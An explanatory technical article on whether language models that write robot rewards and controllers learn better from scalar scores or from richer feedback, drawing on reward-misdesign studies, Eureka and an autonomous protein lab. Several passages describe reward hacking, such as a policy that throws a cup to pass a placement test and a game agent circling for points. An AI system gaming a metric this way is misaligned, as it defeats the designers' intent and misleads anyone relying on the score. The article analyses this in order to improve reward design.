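# Scores versus video and full records as feedback for language models that control robots and other physical or visual systems

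## What a score keeps of an attempt and what it discards

Engineers use large language models to write robot controllers, plans for laboratory machines to carry out, and programs that draw pictures or machine parts. The first version often fails, so the engineers show the model how the run went and ask for another version, sometimes many times. They can show it a single number, a table of statistics, an error message, a written critique, a few images, a video or the complete sensor log. The choice matters because the model has no other access to the run.

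A *policy* is the program or neural network that chooses a robot's actions. In *code-as-policy*, a language model writes that program, with calls to perception and motion functions. A *trajectory*, or rollout, is the full record of observations, actions and states during one attempt. *Reinforcement learning* trains a policy by trial and error. The robot (or a simulation of it) makes attempts, a *reward function* gives a number to each step or attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to raise those numbers. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, points out that the user has to define this function to encourage the behaviour they want.

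A *scalar metric* is a single number that summarises one or more attempts, such as the *success rate*, the share of attempts that pass a fixed test of the final outcome. *Rich feedback* describes what happened or why, as text, images, video or full records. A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes images or video together with text and answers in text. A *video judge* is a VLM that scores or criticises a recording. The *feedback channel* is everything that designers show a model about past attempts before its next one.

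People use feedback to *select* the better of two attempts or policies, to *diagnose* why an attempt failed so that the model changes the right line of code, and to *report* to others how well the system works. One success rate often has to serve all three purposes, and it works better for some than for others.

### Twenty attempts with a cup

Suppose a robot arm has to place a cup on a table. Engineers run 20 attempts and check after each one whether the cup stands upright inside a marked circle. It does in 16 of them, so the success rate is 80%.

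A count of successes in 20 attempts can take 21 values, so it carries at most log₂(21), or about 4.4 bits. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.) The count discards the order of the outcomes, and 4,845 different sequences of success and failure contain exactly 16 successes. If the four failures all come at the end, an engineer would look for a worn gripper pad or a hot motor. If they fall on every fifth attempt, that points to something periodic in how the cups arrive.

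The underlying record is far larger. If an attempt lasts ten seconds and the arm logs 14 sensor values 50 times a second, one attempt produces 7,000 numbers and the whole series produces 140,000. Comparing that with 4.4 bits overstates the loss somewhat, because a joint angle barely changes in a fiftieth of a second and most of the numbers are close to the ones before them. But the record includes the grip force when the cup began to slip, which the score leaves out.

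Two policies can both score 16 out of 20 while behaving very differently. One lowers the cup slowly, waits for contact and opens its fingers, but fails four times because its camera misjudges where the circle is. The other swings the arm and lets go in mid-air, and 16 of its 20 cups happen to land upright. The score gives no basis for choosing between them. Recalibrating the camera after diagnosing the failures would fix the first policy but do little for the second. A customer who reads "80%" in a report would expect the same of either robot.

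The policies differ in *instruction alignment*, which is how closely the behaviour matches the whole instruction, including the manner as well as the end state. If training on the upright-in-the-circle test produced the throw, the throw is also *reward hacking*, which means scoring well through behaviour the designer did not want. The same problem arises when a humanoid throws its package.

More numbers would help somewhat. The cup's speed when it touches the table would distinguish these two policies, but it would not reveal a third policy that drags the cup gently across the tabletop and scratches it. Someone has to think of a metric before the run, and often nobody anticipated the fault that needs diagnosing.

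### When a summary loses nothing

Information theory has an exact statement of what summarising can cost. Let *C* be the cause of a failure, *T* the trajectory, and *S* any summary that someone computes from *T*. The mutual information *I*(*C*; *S*) measures, in bits, how much knowing *S* reduces the uncertainty about *C*. Since *S* depends on *C* only by way of *T*, the *data-processing inequality* holds:

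*I*(*C*; *S*) ≤ *I*(*C*; *T*)

Anything computed from the trajectory, whether a success count, a table of averages or a VLM's written description, contains no more information about the cause than the trajectory itself.

Suppose a failure with the cup has four equally likely causes: the cup slips, the camera misplaces the circle, the arm clips the cup on its way out, or the fingers open too late. Identifying the cause takes two bits. The word "failed" gives no information about the cause because it is the same for all four. The trajectory may well provide both bits, because the grip force drops halfway through the carry only when the cup slips, and a late release produces a distinct pattern in the finger readings.

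The two sides of the inequality are equal when the trajectory adds no information about *C* beyond what *S* provides. Statisticians call such a summary *sufficient* for a particular question. Suppose the question is how likely this policy is to succeed, and the attempts are independent with the same success probability *p*. Any particular sequence with 16 successes in 20 attempts then has probability *p*¹⁶(1 − *p*)⁴, whatever the order. Given the count, each of the 4,845 possible sequences has probability 1/4,845, which doesn't depend on *p*. An engineer can therefore estimate *p* as well from the count as from the full list of outcomes. If *p* changes as the gripper wears, the order can carry information about that change. The trajectories can matter even when *p* is constant, because if all sixteen successful cups landed only a millimetre inside the circle, that would be a reason to doubt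 the 80%.

The inequality applies only to a summary and the record it was computed from, and it ranks the summary lower. It does not rank video against sensor logs, because neither is derived from the other. A camera does not record grip force, and joint sensors do not record where the cup ended up. Even a bare score can add information to a log if it comes from outside the log, for instance from a person who looks at the cup.

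### Information that the reader can use

The data-processing inequality also assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, show why this matters using the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an enemy. By Shannon's standard measure, the messages contain as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text does, because unlimited computation would decrypt them, but a real reader learns nothing from them.

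Their remedy is to measure information relative to a set *V* of prediction methods that the reader is able to use. Take the best predictor of *Y* in *V* that ignores *X*, and record its average surprise (the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to what actually happened). Do the same for the best predictor in *V* that may look at *X*. The difference between the two is the *V*-information from *X* to *Y*:

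*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*)

If *V*, the set of functions a reader can use, contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information and the data-processing inequality holds, so computation cannot add information. For any narrower *V* the inequality can fail, and computation can create usable information, as decryption does. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) gives a more ordinary example, in which a reader limited to linear prediction gets little from data that encode the answer in a highly nonlinear form, however much information the data contain in total.

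*V*-information is an average over cases, and it is never negative because Xu and colleagues require that the reader always be able to ignore the input *X*. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the corresponding quantity for a single case can be negative, in which case the reader would have done better without *X*.

An engineer can paste all 140,000 sensor values into a prompt, and the language model may still fail to find the fault. Twenty lines of analysis code could reduce those values to one sentence, "The grip force fell to zero while the cup was still in the air," and the same model could then repair the program. Feedback can therefore fail because it omits information or because the model can't find the information in it. When a model does better with a summary than with the full record, the result depends as much on how well that model reads the record as on the summary.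 A model that reads long records better could do better with the full record.

### Whether a number can define the goal

The claim that a single number can define what a robot ought to do is often confused with the claim that a single number is enough for the robot to learn it quickly. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) distinguish between using reward to specify a task and using it to lay the "bread crumbs" that lead a learner to a solution.

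The *reward hypothesis* of Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal. Under this hypothesis, some suitable reward exists, but it need not be the success rate. For example, a reward that subtracts points for a hard landing would rank a policy that places an object carefully above one that throws it.

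Abel and colleagues tested the hypothesis on the usual kind of reward, called Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action (and perhaps the next state). They found tasks that no such reward can express. For example, suppose there are two rooms, each with a red and a green button, and the task is to press red in one room and green in the other, no matter which room gets which color. For "red, then green" and "green, then red" to both earn the maximum, each button has to be a best choice in each room, but then "red, then red" earns the maximum too. "Always move in the same direction", with the direction left open, can't be expressed for a similar reason. Abel and colleagues also found such tasks when they drew tasks at random in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks were inexpressible.

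Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out the exact conditions. They start from preferences over whole histories of observations and actions, so the manner of placing a cup counts from the outset. A Markov reward can represent such preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. The first four are the classical ones of von Neumann and Morgenstern for rational choice under uncertainty:

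- completeness: any two prospects are comparable;
- transitivity: preferences do not run in circles;
- independence: mixing both prospects with the same third one leaves their order unchanged;
- continuity: between a better and a worse prospect there is always a break-even gamble.

The fifth condition, which they introduce, requires that adding the same event to the start of two histories only scales the strength of the preference between them, by a factor that depends on that event. The two-button task violates this condition. Bowling and colleagues note that later work by Abel's group fixes this by enlarging the state, which in effect lets the reward depend on the agent's earlier actions.

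Constraints are a more serious problem because they can make a goal impossible to represent with a reward of the required kind. Suppose a café wants as many cups placed per shift as possible, provided that the robot breaks no more than one per shift on average. A slow policy places 10 cups and breaks none, while a fast one places 20 and breaks 2. The café prefers the slow policy because the fast one exceeds the limit. If the robot instead stands idle on half of all shifts, chosen at random, the slow policy averages 5 cups and no breakages, and the fast one averages 10 cups and one breakage. The fast policy is now within the limit, so the café prefers it. This reversal violates the independence condition, so no reward of the required kind represents the café's goal. Risk aversion can also violate the conditions, although Bowling and colleagues show that enlarging the state solves the problem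 in at least their own example.

*The Reward Hypothesis is False* proves that scalar Markov rewards cannot express certain multi-objective, risk-averse and "modal" tasks, where modal tasks concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. It disagrees with Bowling and colleagues less about mathematics than about which preferences should count as goals. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis leaves no room for goals that are incomparable or have no common measure. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022) argue against a related thesis, "reward is enough", which holds that intelligence itself serves the maximisation of reward.

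For placing cups, the harder problem is probably that a suitable reward exists but nobody knows what it is. Abel and colleagues cite a remark by Michael Littman and co-workers that it is difficult to set a meaningful penalty for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork.

### How much faster richer feedback can make learning

Nothing so far addresses how fast a model learns, a question Abel and colleagues explicitly set aside. A reward can define a task perfectly and still be slow to learn from. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) compare a critique of a correct but redundant answer with a critique of a compact answer full of typos. Both critiques may become a reward of 0.8, though the answers need different fixes. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026)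 observe that the usual training signal for language models is "a single bit of information per rollout". Both groups train models on the feedback text itself.

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Wanqiao Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory of learning from text feedback. (The Xu who wrote about usable information is Yilun Xu.) In each round, a learner picks an action and receives a piece of text. For a language model that controls a robot, one action could be a complete program. Every action also has a reward, which the learner never sees. The learner's *regret* is the total reward it misses by not choosing the best action every time.

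The learner starts with a set of hypotheses, each a text that describes the task fully enough to determine both rewards and feedback, and drops those that conflict with the feedback it reads. This works only if the true hypothesis is in the set, and Xu and colleagues make three further assumptions. First, the learner can work out from any hypothesis how good each action would be if that hypothesis were true. Second, it has a *hypothesis verifier*, a function that returns zero when a hypothesis is compatible with the feedback on an action and a penalty when it is not. As with a unit test in programming, failing counts against the hypothesis, but passing doesn't prove it. Third, the feedback is unbiased, meaning that on average no other hypothesis gets a smaller penalty than the true one. A VLM that regularly described a thrown cup as "placed" would violate this last assumption.

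Their central example is a hidden sequence of *L* correct steps, with *n* options at each step. The reward is 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. The table shows how the learning problem grows under four kinds of feedback, with values for *L* = 6 and *n* = 10, ignoring constant factors.

| Feedback after each attempt | Growth | 6 steps, 10 options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are correct | *n*ᴸ | 1,000,000 |
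| Position of the first wrong step | *nL* | 60 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | *L* | 6 |
| All the correct steps | constant | 1 |

With pass-or-fail feedback, the learner can only try whole sequences until one works. If it is told where the first mistake is, it can work out the steps one at a time, with up to ten tries for each. If it is also given the correction, it doesn't need to search for the right step.

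The exponential gap in the example depends on whether the feedback locates the error, not on whether it uses words or numbers. The position of the first wrong step is itself a number, and a partial-credit score that counted the correct steps would also let a learner vary one step at a time and finish in roughly 60 attempts. A pass-or-fail success test does not locate the error, so the learner needs exponentially more attempts.

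The quantity in the table is the *transfer eluder dimension*. It is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which, for each action, two hypotheses that fit the feedback on all earlier actions still disagree about its reward. The older eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013, is the same idea for a learner that sees only rewards. Xu and colleagues prove that the new dimension is never larger than the old one if the feedback is *discriminative*. This means that whenever two hypotheses predict different rewards for an action, the feedback on that action lets the verifier tell them apart to the same degree. Feedback that includes the score along with other information meets this condition if the learner can extract the score. A video may not meet it if the arm hides the cup at the moment of landing, which seems a good reason to send the score along with the video.

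Xu and colleagues designed an algorithm, HELiX, to show that a learner can exploit all this. It keeps every hypothesis that still fits the feedback. If one action is best under all of them, it takes that action. Otherwise it acts on the hypothesis that predicts the highest reward, which tests the prediction. Over *T* rounds its regret grows no faster than *T*³ᐟ⁴ times the square root of the transfer eluder dimension, up to logarithmic terms and a factor for the size of the hypothesis space. The bound on average regret per round therefore halves only when the number of rounds grows sixteenfold. With more structure in the verifier, the rate improves to the square root of *T*, which is standard for learning from rewards. In either case, the guarantee is of little use to a robotics team that can run only thirty attempts.

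In the practical version of HELiX, a language model writes several lines of reasoning as hypotheses, proposes an action for each, and scores every action under every hypothesis. On text versions of Battleship and Minesweeper, HELiX with Claude 3.5 Sonnet collected more reward than the same model did when it reasoned once and acted. These experiments compare two ways of using the same text, not text with scores, so only the proof supports the exponential advantage. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that current models may not propose plausible hypotheses or score actions fairly. Their measure, the transfer eluder dimension, is also not a lower bound on difficulty, because feedback that names the best action makes a problem trivial even when the dimension is infinite.

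How a model handles text feedback can make a large difference to its success. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) describes a method that treats each comment as evidence about a hidden constraint and tests what the model extracted from the comment before relying on it. On a film-recommendation task, the method reached 73% success within 20 evaluated outputs and 86% within 60, compared with 42% and 48% for the best prompting baselines. When the experimenters corrupted the extracted constraints, testing them first held up better than accumulating them directly, as long as the check for false constraints stayed reliable.

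## Choosing what to measure in driving and laboratory experiments

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an early example of reward hacking. In a boat-racing game, the agent went round in circles to hit the same green blocks instead of finishing the race (Google DeepMind, 2020).

Anyone who watches that boat for a minute can see the fault. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues looked for faults that are harder to spot. They read 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and reconstructed ten of the reward functions in detail. They had to write to the authors about nine of the ten because the publications left out part of the problem, such as the length of a time step or the conditions that end a drive.

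### Rewards that score a crash above a parked car

Knox and colleagues propose eight sanity checks for a reward function. A reward function that fails any of the first four in the table is flawed, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving as well as for outcomes |
| Preference order | The reward ranks two drives differently from nearly everyone |
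| Indifference point | The reward allows more risk than people accept |
| Learnable loophole | A trained policy misbehaves in a way that earns points |
| Missing attribute | An outcome that matters has no term in the reward |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome |
| Trial-and-error design | Designers adjusted the reward until their learner did well |
| Incomplete description | The publication omits part of the problem |

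*Reward shaping* means adding or subtracting points for behaviour along the way, to guide the learner towards the real goal. Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of the 19 publications. Some rewards added points for staying near the centre of the lane, and one subtracted points for changing lanes, which would discourage the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Researchers who trained cars in a racing game noticed that the cars failed to take the best line through the track because the reward kept them in the middle.

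The preference check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. The comparison can be calculated for nine of the ten reward functions. Seven of those nine give more points to the car that crashes, although one of the seven comes from the racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.

The reward that came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, shows how this happens. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points per km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 2 points when the car is completely out of its lane and 0.00002 points for total collision damage. A car that drives 500 metres, reaches 60 km/h, leaves its lane and crashes scores 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002, or about 501 points. The collision penalty is equivalent to losing a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. Completing a 1,000-metre route safely at the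 same speed still scores best, at 1,003, because a crashed car misses the points for the rest of the route. But a policy that crashes on every trip scores higher than one that stays parked, which scores 0.

### How often a car may crash before parking scores better

Two of the nine rewards passed the preference check. Knox and colleagues tested them further with the break-even gamble from the continuity axiom. The choice is between staying parked and driving, with probability *p* of arriving and 1 − *p* of crashing halfway. The *indifference point* is the value of *p* at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return.

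One of the two rewards, which Isele and colleagues published in 2018, is for crossing an intersection. It charges 0.01 points per time step of a fifth of a second, charges 10 for a collision and pays 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume that a safe crossing takes 4 seconds and covers about 20 metres, and that a car that never moves runs into the 20-second time limit. The returns are then:

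- safe crossing: 20 × (−0.01) + 1 = 0.8
- crash halfway: 10 × (−0.01) − 10 = −10.1
- staying put: 100 × (−0.01) = −1

Setting −1 = 0.8*p* − 10.1(1 − *p*) gives *p* = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835. Driving therefore scores higher than parking as long as the car crashes on fewer than about one crossing in six. At the break-even rate, the car completes 5.06 safe crossings for each crash and drives half a crossing before the crash itself, or 0.11 km per collision.

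For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 by multiplying the police-reported rate for that age group by 37. None of the nine rewards requires safer driving than that. The strictest, from a system called LeTS-Drive, breaks even at 1.02 km per collision, about 2,000 times the drunk teenager's crash rate, which works out to very roughly one collision per 2,000 km. Such comparisons are crude, since a kilometre of intersections is more dangerous than a kilometre of empty road, and other assumptions about the crossing would change the 0.11 km. But they would have to raise it by a factor of nearly 20,000 to match the teenager's distance per collision.

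The calculation also shows that a setting can affect safety without appearing to. Isele and colleagues used a 60-second limit for intersections where something blocks the view, which are the scenes where caution matters most. If everything else stays the same, a parked car then scores −3, *p* falls to 0.65, and driving outscores parking even if the car crashes on one crossing in three. The longer limit doubles the crash rate at which driving still scores better.

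For the 20-second version to match the drunk teenager, its collision penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000. Designers have a reason to set it lower. Early in training, the car crashes so often that, with a realistic penalty, the algorithm would correctly learn not to drive at all and might never improve. Knox and colleagues reply that this is a learning problem and shouldn't be solved by changing the definition of good driving. They suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

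### What happens when experts tune a reward by hand

All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they chose their rewards had used trial and error. They trained a policy, looked at the result, adjusted the weights and trained again. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied this practice under controlled conditions with 30 participants from four American research universities. Most were PhD students, and all had done research with reinforcement learning or passed an in-depth course on it.

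Each participant had an hour to train an agent in *Hungry Thirsty*, a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at every step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty. The true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

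Even so, 53% of them submitted a reward that failed to encode the task: in at least one arrangement of food and water, the best policy under their reward did worse on the true score than it should have. 83% of the rewards were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% were when they were in opposite corners. A reward can therefore look correct in the cases its designer sees but fail in others.

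Booth and colleagues trace many of these errors to people grading states one at a time. One participant gave 1 to being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 to being fed but thirsty, and −1 to being both hungry and thirsty. The algorithm maximises the total of these scores over time, even though they seem sensible only as a ranking of how pleasant each state is. The safest way to accumulate points is to stay at the water and drink forever, which earns 0.3 on most steps and avoids the risk of being thirsty on the way back from the food. 83% of participants graded states this way, and only 30% remarked on how rewards add up.

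The other problem was overfitting, since a reward can suit one learning algorithm and fail with another. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on every reward that each participant had tried, using three standard algorithms. They counted a participant as overfitting if a discarded reward beat the submitted one by 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 episodes under at least one algorithm. By this test, 15 of the 22 eligible participants (68%) had overfitted. The margin is four steps per episode, and results vary a good deal from run to run, so chance probably accounts for some of the 15. But chance can hardly explain one participant's result, in which a discarded reward scored 138,092 with the DDQN algorithm and the submitted one scored 1,031.

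Booth and colleagues' larger computer experiments give firmer evidence. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions, ranked the rewards by true score, and then repeated this with a different *discount factor*, which sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau between the rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 was 0.07. When they tested 107 rewards with four learning algorithms, tau between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward averaged 232,055 with the algorithm DDQN and 107 with another, A2C. That gap narrowed but did not close when they ran the comparison 30 more times.

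These findings come from one toy world with a known true score, which real tasks rarely have. They still matter when a reward is judged by the policy it produces, as when a language model rewrites rewards based on training results. A policy may be poor because the reward is bad or because the learner is unsuited to a good reward, and the final score does not show which.

### Comparing a reward's ranking with a person's

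One way round this is to judge the reward without training anything. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, ask a person to rank some trajectories, or policies that produce a mix of trajectories, and check how far the reward puts them in the same order. Their *trajectory alignment coefficient* is Kendall's tau with an adjustment for ties:

(*P* − *Q*) / √((*P* + *Q* + *X*₀)(*P* + *Q* + *Y*₀))

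*P* is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and *Q* is the number on which they disagree. *X*₀ is the number of pairs tied only by the reward, and *Y*₀ is the number tied only by the person.

In the driving example, a successful drive has a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A risky policy that succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the return for parking. Suppose a person instead ranks the four options, from best to worst, as success, parking, the risky policy and a crash. The table shows what happens as the penalty for a crash grows.

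| Return for a crash | Return of risky policy | Order under the reward | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 4 | success, risky, parked, crash | (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67 |
| −90 | 0 | success, risky and parked tied, crash | 5/√30 ≈ 0.91 |
| −150 | −6 | success, parked, risky, crash | 6/6 = 1 |

Muslimani and colleagues prove that the coefficient does not change when a designer multiplies the reward by a positive constant or adds *potential-based shaping*. This shaping assigns a value Φ to every state and adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′, where γ is the discount factor. Over an infinite trajectory, the discounted additions cancel except for −Φ of the starting state. If all the trajectories have the same distribution of starting states, every expected return shifts by the same amount, so their order does not change.

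The coefficient depends heavily on which trajectories the person ranks. With a safe crossing, a parked car and a crash, the intersection reward of Isele and colleagues puts all three pairs in the common-sense order, so the coefficient is a perfect 1. Adding a policy that crashes on one crossing in ten exposes the reward's fault. That policy's expected return is −0.29, higher than the −1 for staying put, and the coefficient drops to 0.67. The formula also gives every pair the same weight, so ranking two nearly equal drives in the wrong order lowers the coefficient as much as preferring a dangerous car to a parked one.

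In a user study, 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners selected rewards for Hungry Thirsty, a grid world, to match an expert's preferences. With the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, they chose rewards that produced good policies 41% more often than when they saw only the reward functions. Their perceived mental workload fell by a factor of 1.5, and 82% of them preferred having the coefficient. The differences were statistically significant, though the study was small and used only one environment. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends the measure from tuning rewards by hand to learning them. Both uses require a person to look at whole trajectories first, so the coefficient uses rich feedback to check a number that is quick enough to compute during training.

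### A laboratory that optimised dollars per gram

Laboratory experiments raise the same problem when a language model designs them. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues (2026) connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The task was cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of DNA, nutrients and the contents of broken-up bacteria (the *lysate*) instead of in living cells. GPT-5 wrote recipes for the mixture, robots tested them in plates of 384 wells, and GPT-5 used the results to write the next round's recipes. The lab tested 29,527 recipes in six rounds over six months.

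The target was the ingredient cost per gram of one protein, a green fluorescent protein that laboratories use as a standard test. Instruments measured how brightly each well glowed, and software converted the brightness into grams of protein per litre, the *titer*. Dividing the cost of a litre of mixture by the titer gives dollars per gram. The best recipe cost $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the best published recipe. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) announced "a 40% reduction in protein production cost".

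At first GPT-5 received a file of titers. The lab tested each recipe in four wells, so GPT-5 could detect a problem that an average for each recipe would have concealed. It noted in its notebook entries that the replicates differed by more than 40% in relative terms. Ginkgo's staff then changed several stock solutions that the robots had trouble dispensing, and the typical variation fell to 17%.

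From the fourth round, GPT-5 also saw raw fluorescence values, results from control wells, reagent lot numbers, liquid-handling errors, the quality of the calibration curves and the actual incubation times. Cost and titer both improved sharply. In the same round, however, GPT-5 gained internet access, a computer with data-analysis tools and the paper describing the record recipe, and it also benefited from better lysate and a new DNA template. Smith and colleagues credit the improvement to all of these changes together, and their data can't show how much the additional experimental information contributed.

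GPT-5 made an error in converting units, so every well on one plate received only the glucose and ribose from its ingredient list and produced no protein. A plate with a programming error looks the same as a plate of bad recipes if titer is the only measurement, so someone has to compare the design with what the robots dispensed to tell them apart.

The figure of $422 also needs some unpacking before anyone relies on it:

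- **The source of the saving.** Going by the published figures, a litre of mixture became about $390 cheaper, and only about $65 of that came from the reagents that GPT-5 was varying. The rest came from using less lysate and DNA, and the standard protocol fixed both amounts. GPT-5's contribution was mainly to find recipes that made more protein with those smaller amounts.
- **The vessel.** The cheapest recipe made 3.04 grams per litre in small tubes, 0.66 in 96-well plates and 0.29 in 384-well plates, probably because the mixture gets less oxygen in the plates. A recipe that cost $430 per gram did equally well in tubes and more than twice as well in both kinds of plate. With four tubes per recipe and a spread of about 10%, the difference of $8 could easily be chance.
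- **The protein.** Smith and colleagues tried one of the top recipes on twelve other proteins. Six came out in amounts visible on a standard gel, and a more sensitive test detected nine.

Dollars per gram worked well for selecting recipes for this one protein, but reporting it as the cost of making proteins in general overstates what the experiment measured.

### Auditing and repairing explicit numbers

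Much of this criticism is possible only because the numbers are explicit. Knox and colleagues used the reward formulas and a few assumptions about speed and distance to find seven rewards that favour a crash. They didn't have to train a policy or drive a car. Any reader of the protein study can divide $1,676 per litre by 2.4 grams per litre and recover the $698. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) point out that reward code also needs little enough computation to run in thousands of parallel simulations, whereas large learned reward models need a lot of computation there and are hard to correct when a policy misbehaves. These are good reasons to keep explicit numbers, provided that designers publish enough for others to check them, which nine of the ten driving papers did not do.

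Knox and colleagues propose repairs that keep the reward explicit. They recommend that designers write down the true reward separately from any shaping and report the return with and without the shaping, so that readers can tell a badly trained policy from a badly chosen goal. They also recommend adding terms for outcomes the reward ignores, such as passenger comfort.

Choosing the terms of a driving score is hard. A score based on the fraction of the route completed, for example, rates a taxi that always stops halfway the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, though most passengers would much prefer the second. The terms are also hard to weigh against each other, because comfort, fuel and injuries are measured in different units. Knox and colleagues suggest converting everything into money where possible. The US Department of Transportation already does this for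 small changes in the risk of death, using a value of $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020.

When no single measure is adequate, using two can offset the biases of each. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report how far the cars travel per *disengagement*, when the safety driver takes over or the autonomous mode switches off, and to file a report on every collision. A nervous safety driver who takes over early lowers the distance per disengagement, but also prevents collisions and so raises the distance per collision.

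## Eureka: rewriting robot rewards from training statistics

The participants in Booth and colleagues' study adjusted their rewards by hand after each training run. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, for this step. The system has GPT-4 write reward functions for simulated robots and trains policies on them. To revise the rewards, GPT-4 then receives a table of numbers about the training, but no video of the robot. Many later systems build on this loop or use it as a baseline, so it is the natural reference case for feedback that consists only of numbers.

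### How the loop works

The designer gives Eureka a description of the task, the part of the simulator's code that lists what can be measured, and a *fitness function*, which scores a finished policy. For a humanoid that should run as fast as possible, fitness is forward speed. For an arm that opens a cabinet, it is 1 if the cabinet opens past a set point and 0 otherwise. An arm that moves at random almost never scores 1, so fitness is a poor training signal. GPT-4 has to write a reward that guides the policy toward the goal in smaller steps. Formally, if *A*(*R*) is the policy that the learning algorithm produces from reward *R*, and *F* is the fitness function, Eureka searches for the *R* that maximizes *F*(*A*(*R*)).

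Each round has four steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently. Each is a piece of Python code that returns a total and the separate components of that total.
2. A standard learning algorithm, PPO, trains one policy on each reward function that runs without errors.
3. The fitness function scores the policies, and Eureka keeps the reward behind the best one.
4. Eureka sends GPT-4 the code of that reward with a summary of its training, the *reward reflection*, and asks for improved versions.

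After five rounds, Eureka returns the reward with the highest fitness from any round. For each task, Ma and colleagues ran five such searches and trained as many as 400 policies.

Writing 16 rewards at once makes it likely that at least one will run. If 70% of rewards crashed, all 16 would crash only 0.3% of the time. Rewards that run can still produce very different policies. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark that reimplements 14 methods of this kind, shows one round of Eureka on a task in which a robot arm presses a button. The model used in place of GPT-4 wrote eight rewards, and the resulting policies had success rates from 0% to 89%.

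### Reading a table of training statistics

The reflection has a row for each reward component, listing its value at ten points in training and its maximum, mean and minimum. Similar rows cover fitness and the length of the attempts. All the values are averages over many simulated copies of the robot, so they don't show how individual attempts went. In one published example, GPT-4 received 52 numbers about a humanoid's entire training.

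The prompt also tells GPT-4 how to interpret them:

- If the success rate stays near zero, rewrite the whole reward function.
- If a component hardly changes, the algorithm cannot optimise it as written, so change its scale, rewrite it or drop it.
- If a component is much larger than the others, rescale it.

Suppose an arm has to carry a cup to a marked circle 20 centimetres away, and the first reward produces this invented table:

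| Average value | Start | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand near cup | 0.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 |
| Cup near circle | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Cup upright | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Success rate | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The success rate alone would be the same if the arm had never reached the cup, but the table shows that the hand reaches the cup and that the cup then stays where it is. Waiting beside the cup earns 9 points per time step, so the reward does little to encourage anything else. The third rule therefore suggests dividing the first component by ten.

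The second rule applies to "cup near circle". Suppose its formula is exp(−20*d*), where *d* is the distance to the circle in metres. At 20 centimetres the reward is 0.018, and moving the cup 5 centimetres closer adds only 0.03. If the coefficient is changed from 20 to 5, the same movement adds 0.10, which gives the algorithm a clearer signal. Strictly, the zero success rate calls for a complete rewrite, but these two repairs address the fault shown in the table.

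"Cup upright" is also flat, but this is harmless because the arm has not touched the cup. Dropping this component would remove the only protection against tipping the cup once the arm starts to carry it. A row can be flat because the policy cannot learn something or because it has nothing left to learn, and the rule covers only the first case.

### Wrong diagnoses that still raised the score

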